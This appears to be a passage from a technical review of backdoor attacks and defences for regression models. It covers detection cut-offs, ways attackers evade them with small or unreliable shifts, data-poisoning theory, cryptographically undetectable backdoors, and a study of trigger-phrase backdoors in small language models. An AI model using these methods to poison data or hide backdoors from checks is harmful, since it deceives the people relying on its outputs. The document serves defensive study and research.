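This is the right reference when a defender has a suspected trigger and compares the same input with and without it. To see why, write r for the model's residual on the original house, y′ for the true value of the altered house, r′ for the residual that a clean model would have on it, and b for the backdoor's contribution. Since f(x) = y − r, the comparison gives:

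f(A(x)) − f(x) = (y′ − y) + (r − r′) + b

Subtracting the prediction before an edit from the prediction after it removes the house's price and most of the model's error. A model that undervalues a house because it has no data on the sea view will undervalue it by about the same amount after someone edits the bathroom field. If the residuals before and after the edit, r and r′, each have a standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then r − r′ has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 20,000 dollars and ρ = 0.99, that is about 2,800 dollars. A 30,000-dollar shift is 1.5 standard deviations of the residuals but more than ten standard deviations of their difference. A harmless edit changes the prediction by (y′ − y) + (r − r′), where y and y′ are the true prices before and after the edit, without the shift b that a backdoor adds. The defender needs to know how large this harmless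 change can be.

The defender's alterations to clean records should resemble the suspected trigger in kind and size. If the trigger changes three fields of a house record, the defender should change three comparable fields to other realistic values. Rounding the floor area to the nearest square metre would barely change the predicted price, and the resulting cut-off would be so low that real renovations would look like attacks.

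*STRIP* (2019) defends classifiers by altering each incoming image many times and measuring the entropy of the predicted classes. A strong trigger keeps the predicted class the same whatever else changes in the image, so the entropy is low. The closest equivalent for a regressor would be to check for low variance in the predictions on altered inputs, but this would only work against a backdoor with a fixed target. An absolute shift moves every prediction by the same D, leaving the variance unchanged. A relative shift multiplies the spread by m, which makes it slightly larger if m is above 1.

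### From clean scores to a cut-off

Suppose the defender has n clean examples and gives each a score s, such as the size of the change after a harmless alteration. The simplest cut-off that comes with a guarantee is a quantile. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact form. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and use the score in position

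k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 clean houses and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest change. The argument is short. If a new clean example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the cut-off at most 5% of the time. Nothing in this depends on the shape of the distribution. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) applies the rule to the absolute residuals of a regression model, which gives an interval of f(x) plus or minus the cut-off.

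When α is below 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n and the cut-off is infinite. This is inconvenient but correct, because 50 clean examples are too few to estimate how large a shift occurs once in 200 clean cases.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.5% from 50 clean images. The quantile rule would have needed 199. They passed each image through a classifier and a repaired copy of it, and measured how much the repair reduced the classifier's confidence. They then fitted a distribution, such as a normal curve, to the clean results and flagged any image whose result had a probability below 0.005 under that distribution. They acknowledge that the real false-alarm rate may differ, because 50 images are too few to estimate the distribution precisely.

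Most engineers would first try setting the threshold at the mean of the clean scores plus k standard deviations, which amounts to fitting a normal curve. If the scores are normally distributed and only upward shifts count, k = 3 gives about one false alarm in 740. Errors in house prices probably have heavier tails. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the only general upper limit on the false alarm rate is 1/(1 + k²), or one in ten at k = 3.

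A single bad example can also shift the mean and standard deviation a lot. Suppose ten supposedly clean changes, in thousands of dollars, are −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 30, where the 30 comes from a triggered record included by mistake. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 9.7, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is about 32, and the triggered record passes. No single value among ten can lie that far above their mean, however large it is, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation.

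A robust version replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

cut-off = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data are normal. For the ten changes above, the median is 0.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so with k = 3 the cut-off is about 7.2 and the triggered record stands out. Obioma and colleagues standardise their detection scores this way. The MAD can fail with models built from decision trees, whose predictions often don't change at all after a small alteration. If more than half the changes are exactly zero, the MAD is zero and the rule flags any movement.

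All of these rules control false alarms, but the defender can't use them to estimate how many attacks will be missed. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) set cut-offs for STRIP that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of clean images, and STRIP still missed a very high share of the triggered images from two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier detection method gave indistinguishable scores to the clean and poisoned images of one attack, so moving the cut-off could only trade false alarms for missed attacks or the reverse. Of the twelve earlier classifier defences the paper compared, nine needed a threshold set by hand and the other three needed clean data.

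### One house, a hundred houses, ten thousand tests

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, as before, a 30,000-dollar shift on one house is 1.5 standard deviations, and no sensible cut-off would flag it. But if 100 houses with the suspected trigger have sold, and the model overpriced them by 30,000 dollars on average, the evidence is much stronger. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 20,000/√100 = 2,000 dollars, so the shift is 15 standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. Obioma and colleagues make the same point about poisoned training data: the error in estimating the attack's shared effect falls as 1/√n, so with each additional poisoned event the model learns more and the defender has more evidence.

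House-price errors are not independent, because they share causes such as a new railway line or a fall in the market since the model's last update. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of the average is about 6,600 dollars instead of 2,000, and the same shift is 4.5 standard errors. That is still strong evidence, but adding more houses would reduce the standard error very little. Comparing each house's predictions with and without the trigger avoids most of the problem, because the shared error appears in both and cancels.

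The defender also has to know which 100 houses to average, and searching for them means running many tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a check of 10,000 clean houses flags about 100. The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides α by the number of tests. Obioma and colleagues do this for forecasting models that read many series (channels) at once. With C channels, each checked in two ways, a channel tested alone must exceed

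Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2C))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. They set α to 0.001. For one of their datasets, with 307 traffic sensors, the cut-off is about 4.65, compared with 3.09 for a single test. They don't present this as an exact guarantee, because the method also uses the data to choose which events to test.

Bonferroni's correction fits badly with the quantile rule. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work with a form of the rule that gives each new case a probability. With high scores as the suspicious ones, it is:

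p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A p-value computed from n clean examples can never fall below 1/(n + 1). To test 10,000 houses with a 5% chance of any false alarm, a defender has to flag only houses with p-values of 0.000005 or less, which requires at least 199,999 clean examples. A defender who can tolerate a few false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα divided by the number of tests, and flags those k cases. This is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases at or below α. With α set to 5%, if 100 of the 10,000 houses carry a trigger and all score higher than every clean example, 1,999 clean examples are enough to flag them.

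These tests all use the same clean set, so an unusual clean set distorts them all. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average. But Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into a single test, can raise too many false alarms. When there are three times as many test cases as clean ones and both numbers are large, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

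### Dollars, percentages and logarithms

The defender also has to decide whether to measure a shift in dollars or as a percentage. The next table applies cut-offs of 20,000 dollars and 8% to both an attack that adds 30,000 dollars and one that adds 10%.

| Ordinary prediction | Attack | Size of shift | Over 20,000 dollars? | Over 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | plus 30,000 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
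| 50,000 | times 1.1 | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| 2,000,000 | plus 30,000 | 1.5% | Yes | No |
| 2,000,000 | times 1.1 | 200,000 | Yes | Yes |

An absolute cut-off misses relative shifts on cheap houses, while a relative cut-off misses absolute shifts on expensive ones. Using both would catch more shifts, but the absolute cut-off would raise many false alarms on expensive houses. If a model's median error is 7.5% of the price, roughly the figure for Zillow's off-market estimates, half of its predictions for two-million-dollar houses miss by more than 150,000 dollars. A residual cut-off of 20,000 dollars would flag most predictions at that price. A percentage cut-off is better suited to errors that scale with price, and the absolute shifts it misses are too small to matter much to anyone buying such an expensive house.

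Logarithms turn the percentage rule into a single fixed cut-off. The defender scores each comparison as

|ln f(A(x)) − ln f(x)|

On a log scale, multiplying a predicted price by m gives a score of |ln m| whatever the price. Errors proportional to price also have the same spread at every price, so cheap and expensive houses can share one clean distribution. Doubling and halving a price get equal scores, although as percentage changes they are +100% and −50%.

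Percentages and logarithms don't work well for measuring shifts near zero. If the network prices a 1-cent option at 12 cents, it is off by 1,100%, even though 11 cents is its average error. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, which rules out that method for quantities such as profits or temperatures in Celsius. A practical compromise is to flag a shift only if it exceeds both a fixed amount and a percentage. For the options in the 2021 attack, these might be 30 cents and 10%. This test would catch the planted 50% overpricing on an 8-dollar option, where it adds 4 dollars, but miss it on a 40-cent option, where it adds 20 cents.

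Errors can also depend on the type of property. A model may be accurate for city flats of any price but poor for farms. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) finds that a single ranking of all clean scores is generally ineffective at detecting a case that is unusual only for its type. Its localised p-values give more weight to clean examples that resemble the case under test, so a farm is compared mainly with other farms. However, fewer clean examples then count towards each decision, and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee needs an additional correction.

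### Small and contaminated clean sets

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a clean hold-out set as a standard assumption in the field. Most of those papers don't discuss what the defence does to a model with no backdoor, so readers often can't tell its false-alarm rate.

The quantile rule's guarantee is weaker than it sounds when the clean set is small. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that it holds on average over all the clean sets a defender might have collected, and any particular set can do worse. With 19 clean houses and a target of 5%, the cut-off is the largest of the 19 scores. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power 19) that all 19 scores fall below the level that 10% of clean houses exceed, which makes the real false-alarm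 rate more than double the target. With 99 houses, the chance of a rate that high is about 2.5%. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of defenders, say 90%, instead of on average, but the adjusted test sometimes detects less.

Du and colleagues' detector for image models raised more false alarms when it had less clean data, even though its cut-off is fixed in advance. It wrongly flagged two of ten clean models when the clean set was 5% of the full dataset, one at 10% and none at 15%. These counts are small, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a small alteration that fools a clean model is easier to find when it only has to work on a few images.

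Contamination in the clean set usually makes the test miss more attacks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that high-scoring outliers in that set raise the cut-off, so the test gives fewer false alarms but misses more outliers. With 1,000 supposedly clean houses and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cut-off is the 991st-lowest score. If just 20 of those houses carry the trigger and have the 20 highest scores, the cut-off is the shift of a triggered house, and roughly half of all later triggered houses will pass.

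Dropping all the highest scores also removes legitimate records of unusual houses and sets the cut-off too low. Bashari and colleagues suggest manually checking a small number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. Their result does not hold if an attacker who can write to the clean set adds examples with unusually low scores. This lowers the cut-off and causes repeated false alarms, which may lead the defender to switch off the detector.

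### Shifts that stay below the cut-off

An attacker who can estimate the cut-off can choose a shift just under it. In the earlier example, the changes in prediction from harmless alterations had a standard deviation of about 2,800 dollars, so a cut-off at three standard deviations is around 8,500 dollars. A backdoor that adds 8,000 dollars would stay under the cut-off for most houses. That is only 2.7% of the price of a 300,000-dollar house, but a seller with 1,000 houses would gain 8 million dollars if buyers paid the predicted prices.

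The defender can detect smaller shifts by averaging the change in predicted price over several houses. If the defender inserts the suspected trigger into 25 clean houses and the changes are independent, the average has a standard error of about 570 dollars, so a shift of 8,000 dollars is 14 standard errors. An attacker who keeps the shift below the cut-off therefore avoids detection only as long as the defender tests one house at a time or hasn't found the trigger.

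An attacker can also make the backdoor unreliable. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), which concerns classifiers, points out that attackers usually aim for the highest possible success rate, and that this has influenced how researchers design and test defences. Suppose a trigger adds 30,000 dollars to one house in ten and nothing to the rest, so the average shift is 3,000. If the defender measures the shift from the residuals of 100 sold houses, the standard error is at least 2,000. The average shift is then at most 1.5 standard errors, compared with 15 if the trigger worked every time. The median shift is close to zero, so taking medians on the suspected inputs would hide this attack, although medians are a good way to protect the clean reference from a few bad records. The defender should compare the largest changes on the suspected inputs with the largest changes from harmless alterations.

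### Clean models from a different training recipe

Some detectors score whole models instead of single inputs, so their clean data are other models. This assumes that the next clean model comes from the same source as the reference models, and small differences in training can break that assumption. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests such a detector on small language models with a backdoor that made them agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The detector uses only the weights. It measures how strongly additional training changed the model's handling of each word fragment, in standard deviations above a group of clean models, and takes the highest value as the model's score. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score among clean models kept out of that group.

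The detector flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two clean ones, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the cut-off. Khilar had trained these two at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. All the models previously used to measure false alarms had come from the same training recipe.

In this test, rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. But six clean models is a small sample. For one of the three model families, the cut-off came from a single clean model, and by the quantile rule the next clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it. If the cut-off is the highest clean score, adding more clean models can only raise it, so a defender with a large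 collection would start to miss weak backdoors. Setting the cut-off at a fixed quantile of the clean scores avoids this problem.

A defender who compares a purchased house-price model with home-made clean ones may wrongly flag it if it has weaker regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model's response smooth). Such a model may react more strongly to every alteration, harmless or not, and so exceed a cut-off set from smoother models. Computing the cut-off from the purchased model's own response to harmless alterations avoids this mismatch. But the seller may have trained the model to overreact to those alterations too, which raises the cut-off and lets a larger shift go unflagged. Khilar had a related difficulty when choosing which layers to scan, because each rule that relied on the size of the suspect model's weight changes gave the attacker something to adjust. A house-price model trained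 to overreact, however, tends to make larger errors on clean houses, which the buyer can measure.

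## Why training teaches the shift: theoretical results, 2022 to 2026

Clean-data tests work only if the defender can find inputs on which a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that an attacker who builds the whole model can keep the defender from finding such inputs. An attacker who can only add training examples has to teach the model the shift through false target values, and theory can predict much of what the model then learns.

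### Backdoors that queries can't find

The 2022 paper imagines a bank that hires a firm to train a loan model. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells customers advice on which few digits of their application to change. The paper's formal definition of a regression backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains the model and also produces a secret key. The other takes an ordinary input x, the key and a target t, and returns an altered input x′. The model's outputs run from −1 to 1, and t is one of these two extremes. The algorithms form a (γ, β)-regression backdoor if, for either target,

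‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and |f(x′) − t| ≤ β

As before, γ limits the change to the input, and β limits how far the output can miss its target. If the scale from −1 to 1 stands for house prices from zero to a million dollars, the attacker must be able to make the model predict a price near zero or near a million, and a β of 0.02 allows a miss of 10,000 dollars. The definition therefore describes a fixed-target attack with two targets. It doesn't cover a backdoor that adds 30,000 dollars to every price, although that would probably be more useful to a dishonest seller.

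A backdoor is "undetectable" if a defender with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of telling the backdoored model from one that the agreed training algorithm would have produced. Realistic here means that the defender's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of a cryptographic signature. In the black-box version of the definition, the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, the defender also sees every weight.

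The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds the public key into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs whichever extreme the message specifies, and otherwise it makes its ordinary prediction. The output hits the target exactly, so β is zero. A defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Collecting other people's triggered inputs doesn't help to make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but most of modern cryptography also relies on it.

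The proof depends on which inputs get a changed output, and the new output can be anything. An attacker could return f(x) + D or m f(x) for signed inputs, and the shift would be just as hard to find by querying. However, the input must hold the signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. These fit easily in a photograph, but the option-pricing network's five inputs leave very little room for them.

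A defender who inspects the weights may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The paper's white-box result removes this weakness for a classifier whose first layer computes random cosine features, cos(2π(g·x + b)), and whose training sets only the weights that combine them. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g from a rigged distribution in which g·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half, but otherwise runs the training honestly. Adding k to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, and so of their weighted sum, which changes the class. To tell the rigged vectors from honest ones, a defender would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

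According to a footnote, the same model could return a number between −1 and 1 instead of a class, but the paper gives no separate theorem for this case. By the formula, adding k would change a prediction f(x) to roughly −f(x). On the house-price scale above, a prediction of $300,000 would become $700,000, and a prediction of $500,000 would not change. Few attackers would choose this effect, and it doesn't meet the paper's definition of a regression backdoor unless the original prediction was near an extreme.

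Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor, because in most natural versions of the signature construction, ordinary examples produce no gradient in the part of the model that checks signatures. The paper proposes a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor. The defender makes many copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy and averages the predictions. Triggered inputs are extremely rare, so most noisy copies get an ordinary prediction. However, the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

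### The average label change becomes the shift

The authors of the 2022 paper doubt that data poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical defences can pick out poisoned examples. Obioma and colleagues identify what such an attacker can't avoid leaving in the data. Write Y₀ for the target value an example would naturally have, Δ for the attacker's change to it, and T for an indicator that is 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The poisoned target is

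Y = Y₀ + TΔ

Now consider all the examples with the same input x, and suppose the model predicts c for them. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − c)²

The model can't affect the variance. It can make the second part zero by predicting the conditional average, c = E[Y | x]. For an input that carries the trigger, substituting Y₀ + Δ gives

f(x) = E[Y₀ | x] + E[Δ | x]

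The first term is the prediction the model would have learned from clean data, including any legitimate effect of the trigger, and the second is the backdoor. The model's output therefore shifts by the average change the attacker made to the targets of such examples, and there is no backdoor if that average is zero.

The three effects on a house price follow. If the attacker adds D to every triggered target, the average change is D and the model learns an absolute shift. If the attacker multiplies the targets by m, each change is (m − 1)Y₀, so the average is (m − 1)E[Y₀ | x] and the prediction becomes m times what it would have been. If the attacker replaces each target with t, the average change is t − E[Y₀ | x] and the prediction becomes t.

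The model learns the average change, so the individual changes don't have to match. An attacker who adds random amounts between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars, averaging 30,000, teaches the same shift as one who always adds 30,000. The model learns no shift from random changes that average zero, and an experiment by Obioma and colleagues on traffic data supports this. The implanted effect was 0.748 when the false targets combined a shared rise with random changes of shape, and 0.025 with the random changes alone.

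The average must be zero for each kind of input, not just overall. An attacker could raise the prices of triggered houses in expensive districts by 30,000 dollars and lower those of the other triggered houses by the same amount. The overall average would be zero, but a model that knows the district could learn both shifts. Obioma and colleagues tried a similar attack that pushed each target in the direction the series had been moving before the trigger. On electricity data, the forecasting networks FEDformer and iTransformer both learned the pattern, with implanted effects between 0.68 and 0.70. On traffic data, the effect was at least 0.55 for iTransformer and no more than 0.064 for FEDformer.

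FEDformer's failure on the traffic data shows the main limit of the proposition, which applies to a model that can represent any function and has reached the minimum error on unlimited data. A real network may miss a shift that this ideal model would learn. The proposition also doesn't give the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Defenders can't use it directly to detect an attack, because they see neither the natural targets nor which inputs carry the trigger.

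The first term of the formula can also be large. In one test on weather data, a model trained only on clean data with squared error had an apparent implanted effect of 0.648, because the trigger itself moved the forecast towards the attacker's target.

### When only some triggered examples are false

Some triggers also occur in clean records. Suppose an attacker adds D to the target values of a fraction q of the training examples with the trigger and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is then qD, which is the shift a model learns when trained with squared error. If the attacker instead multiplies the values by m, the model learns a factor of 1 + q(m − 1).

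Both formulas use q, the share of poisoned examples among triggered examples, rather than their share of the whole dataset. At least for the ideal model, only q matters of the two, which is why attackers prefer rare triggers. To reach the success band in the 2021 option attack, q had to be at least 0.8, or four mispriced samples for every honest one in the trigger region, and the attackers had far more than that. A seller who used "three bathrooms" as the trigger for a house-price model would need more false sales than there were honest sales of three-bathroom houses. The seller could instead use fewer false sales with more exaggerated prices. With q = 0.1, adding 300,000 dollars to each false price teaches the model a shift of 30,000 dollars, but prices that wrong are easy to spot in the data.

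Training with absolute error changes the result, because total absolute error is smallest when the prediction is the median of the targets. Raising a prediction by one dollar reduces the error by a dollar for each target above the prediction and adds a dollar for each target below, so the best prediction has half the targets on each side. Suppose D is $30,000 and the natural prices of otherwise identical houses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The table shows the shift that an ideal model learns.

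| False share of triggered records, q | Squared error | Absolute error, σ = 5,000 | Absolute error, σ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 700 | 2,300 |
| 30% | 9,000 | 2,800 | 8,000 |
| 45% | 13,500 | 6,700 | 13,200 |
| 55% | 16,500 | 23,300 | 16,800 |
| 70% | 21,000 | 27,200 | 22,000 |
| 90% | 27,000 | 29,300 | 27,700 |

When σ is 5,000, the honest and false prices form two separate groups, and the median jumps from one to the other as q passes one half. When σ is 20,000, the groups overlap so much that absolute error gives almost the same shifts as squared error.

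Training on absolute error therefore protects a model when false prices are a minority among triggered records and lie far outside the noise. An attacker also gains nothing by exaggerating a false price, since moving it further from the rest doesn't move the median. But this training gives no protection when the trigger is so rare that nearly all the triggered records come from the attacker, because their median is then the false price.

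Obioma and colleagues' experiments fit this. Forecasting attacks usually train the target model on Smooth L1, a loss that squares small errors and grows linearly with large ones. They retrained FEDformer with three different losses on data poisoned by BackTime, a forecasting attack that generates the triggers it inserts into the series. For one set of traffic sensors, the implanted effect was 0.774 with Smooth L1, 0.732 with squared error and 0.776 with absolute error. The choice of loss made little difference, as one would expect if clean histories seldom contain the trigger.

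### One poisoned record in a linear model

The ideal model learns from a trigger however rare it is. Training a real model usually penalizes large weights, and a single poisoned record may be too weak to overcome that penalty. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies how little poisoned data an attack needs against models that estimate class probabilities. The amount depends on the size and direction of the trigger and on how the clean data are distributed. The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean examples thin out fastest. If clean examples don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction can work.

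*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* takes this to the limit of one poisoned example among n and proves a result for linear regression. The model predicts w·x, and training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ (w·x − y)²

where a smaller C means a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacker knows C, n, the length R of the longest possible clean record, and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs, but none of the individual records. The attacker picks a random direction, adds one record xₚ of length r in that direction, and gives it the target B.

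If this record is long enough, the trained model must price it no more than φ below B. Suppose the model priced it lower. The record would then pull the weights towards itself with a force of at least Cφr². The clean records could pull back with a force of at most 2CBnτRr, where τ measures how closely any of them lines up with the random direction, and the penalty could add less than B. The record's pull grows with the square of r, while the other two grow more slowly or not at all. For a long enough record, its pull would therefore exceed theirs combined, so the weights would still be moving and training couldn't have finished.

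At test time the attacker adds a multiple α of the same record to an ordinary input, with

α = (B − w·x) / (w·xₚ)

The prediction becomes w·x + α(w·xₚ), which equals B. The attacker needs query access to the poisoned model because the formula contains the model's predictions for both the input under attack (w·x) and the poisoned record (w·xₚ).

The researchers tested the attack on two regression datasets, each with about 2,000 training records. Parkinsons predicts patients' motor impairment from 19 attributes, most of them voice measurements, and Abalone predicts a shellfish's age from eight physical attributes. With full query access, one poisoned record was enough to make every patched input produce the attacker's value, B. The attack was less accurate when the researchers allowed only a single query, to get the model's prediction for the poisoned record, or no queries at all, because they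 then used the true target y in place of the prediction w·x. If the model has learned the poisoned record perfectly, the patched output misses B by the model's ordinary residual, y − w·x, which explains why the attack without queries worked better on more accurate models. Using y also assumes that the attacker knows the true value, which the seller of a house may know only roughly.

The theorem requires a much longer poisoned record than the experiments did. The required length is at least about 2BnτR/φ, so it grows with the size of the training set unless the random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean record. Random directions tend to be almost perpendicular to the records in high dimensions, but not with eight attributes. For a dataset the size of Abalone, a 95% guarantee requires a poisoned record more than 3,000 times as long as the longest clean one. In the Parkinsons experiment,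 a poisoned record no longer than the longest clean one was enough.

### Same patch, same number of dollars

The attack is simplest when a field is zero in every clean record, as a field for lighthouses might be in a house-price model. Suppose the attacker adds one record with a 3 in that field, zeros everywhere else and a price of 500,000 dollars. With C = 1, minimising the training formula gives the field a weight of about 157,900 dollars per unit, and only the poisoned record affects that weight. The paper proves that in such a case the poisoned and clean models agree on every clean input, so no number of tests on clean houses could reveal the backdoor. The researchers confirmed this agreement by adding a column of zeros to their data, after which the two models' predictions for 100 test records were identical to two decimal places.

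To raise a house's predicted price from 300,000 to 500,000 dollars, the attacker enters 1.27 in the lighthouse field. Raising a 50,000-dollar house to the same price takes an entry of 2.85. An attacker who can't query the model and enters the same number for every house faces the limit noted earlier for linear models. Entering 0.19, for instance, adds 30,000 dollars to every prediction. A 10% shift would require a different entry for each house, proportional to its predicted price.

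There are two ways round this. If the developer trained the model on the logarithm of the price, a fixed entry produces a relative shift, with no need to query each house. The other way is a nonlinear model, and a single unit of the kind found in most neural networks is enough. Let s be the ordinary linear prediction, S a number larger than any price, and T an input field that is 1 for triggered houses and 0 for the rest. The model

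f = s + 0.1 × max(0, s + S·T − S)

leaves ordinary houses alone, because s − S is negative and the maximum is zero. When T is 1, the two S terms cancel and the model adds a tenth of s, so a 300,000-dollar house becomes 330,000 and a 50,000-dollar house 55,000.

The one-poison paper also has a theorem for very wide neural networks without constant terms, trained on targets of −1 and 1. It guarantees only that a triggered output isn't negative, which is enough for an attacker to choose a class but not to set a predicted price. The paper's experiments with neural networks are all on classification.

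### The limits of the one-poison result

When the clean data do use the poisoned direction, the guarantee about ordinary predictions is weaker. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* extends a bound by Wang, Kundu and colleagues from classification to regression. Under this bound, a poisoned model's expected error on clean data is at most n/(n − 1) times its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, with both errors measured against the best possible model. The factor is only 1.0005 for 2,000 records, but the bound doesn't limit the error on the mixture, which a very long record could increase. In the experiments, clean error rose modestly in some cases.

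The researchers chose not to study whether a defender could detect the attack. This matters more than it would for an attack with thousands of poisoned records, because deleting one record removes the whole backdoor. Even a simple check would catch a record 3,000 times as long as any other, or one with a 3 in a field that is otherwise always zero. A random direction also changes every field at once, which could give a house a fractional number of bathrooms or a negative floor area. The patch has to avoid detection too, since the attacker submits it with a live input. The paper reports patches no longer than the longest clean record for only one of its seven datasets, which is on spam email. The poisoned record in the Parkinsons experiment would have passed a check on length, but the paper doesn't report whether its individual values were plausible for a patient.

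## Image models, 2022 to 2025: fixed outputs, adjustable shifts and a detector

A photograph gives an attacker far more room to hide a trigger than a house record or the five inputs of the option-pricing network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and small changes to many of them are hard to see. Researchers have built backdoors that make image models multiply crowd counts, output a fixed gaze direction or add points to quality scores. DRMGuard, Du and colleagues' detector for such models, searches only for fixed outputs.

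### Crowd counts multiplied by a chosen factor

A crowd-counting network takes a photograph and outputs a density map, a grid of numbers with a small peak for each person. The numbers in each peak sum to about one, so adding up the map gives the count. *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that aims to multiply that count by a chosen ratio, from 0.05 (which hides 19 of every 20 people) to 3. The attacker alters between 5% and 20% of the training images, along with their target maps, but doesn't interfere with training itself.

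The attacker lowers the count by deleting heads at random from the target map. To raise it by ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, the attacker adds false heads next to real ones. For ratios of 2 and 3, the attacker multiplies the finished map.

The small patches that work on classifiers had almost no effect here. A patch affects only the density near it, while the attacker wants to change the count across the whole scene. Sun and colleagues therefore blend a picture of rain, snow or light over the entire photograph, so that 30% of each pixel's value comes from the trigger picture. Rain and snow, which consist of many scattered points, worked better than light.

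The table gives the predicted count on rainy images as a multiple of the true count, averaged over a test set of Shanghai street scenes. It covers five networks, each trained with 10% of the training images poisoned.

| Intended ratio | Lowest of five networks | Highest of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
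| 3 | 2.48 | 3.05 |

The printed formula for this measure also divides by the intended ratio, but the reported values only make sense without that division. The reported values are averages, so images where the attack overshoots can offset images where it falls short. On ordinary images, average counts stayed within 7% of the truth except in two cases. A network called SFANet counted 17% too many people after poisoning with a ratio of 2 and 23% too many with a ratio of 3, errors that a routine test might have caught.

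Rain by itself also changes the count. An unpoisoned CSRNet, another of the five, counted 25% too many people in rainy images, compared with 13% too many after poisoning with a ratio of 1.2. When Sun and colleagues added rain to training images but left the maps correct, the excess fell to 5%, so training on rainy images mostly teaches the network to ignore rain. The altered maps therefore account for about 8 of the 13 percentage points of excess after poisoning.

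Pruning was a poor defense against the attack with a ratio of 0.2. Removing neurons that barely activate on clean images could bring the counts on rainy images back to 95% of the true number, but the network then overcounted ordinary crowds by 83%, and its mean absolute error rose from 92 people to 416. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, left the counts on rainy images at a quarter of the true number.

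### One direction for every face

Attacks on face models have mostly used fixed targets. A gaze model outputs two angles that give the direction a person is looking, and a head-pose model outputs three (yaw, pitch and roll). Driver-monitoring systems use such models to check whether a driver is watching the road, and exam software uses them to check whether a student is looking at the screen. To fool either system, an attacker only needs the model to output one acceptable direction, whatever the person is really doing.

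In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025) used white tape as a backdoor trigger for a gaze-estimation model. They pasted white squares onto faces in the training images and set the target for those images to zero degrees on both angles. Four volunteers then followed a red square from corner to corner on a monitor. When they wore the tape, the model's output was on average between 1.0 and 1.7 degrees from the zero-degree target. Without it, the distance was between 9.8 and 18.9 degrees, because the model was tracking their eyes.

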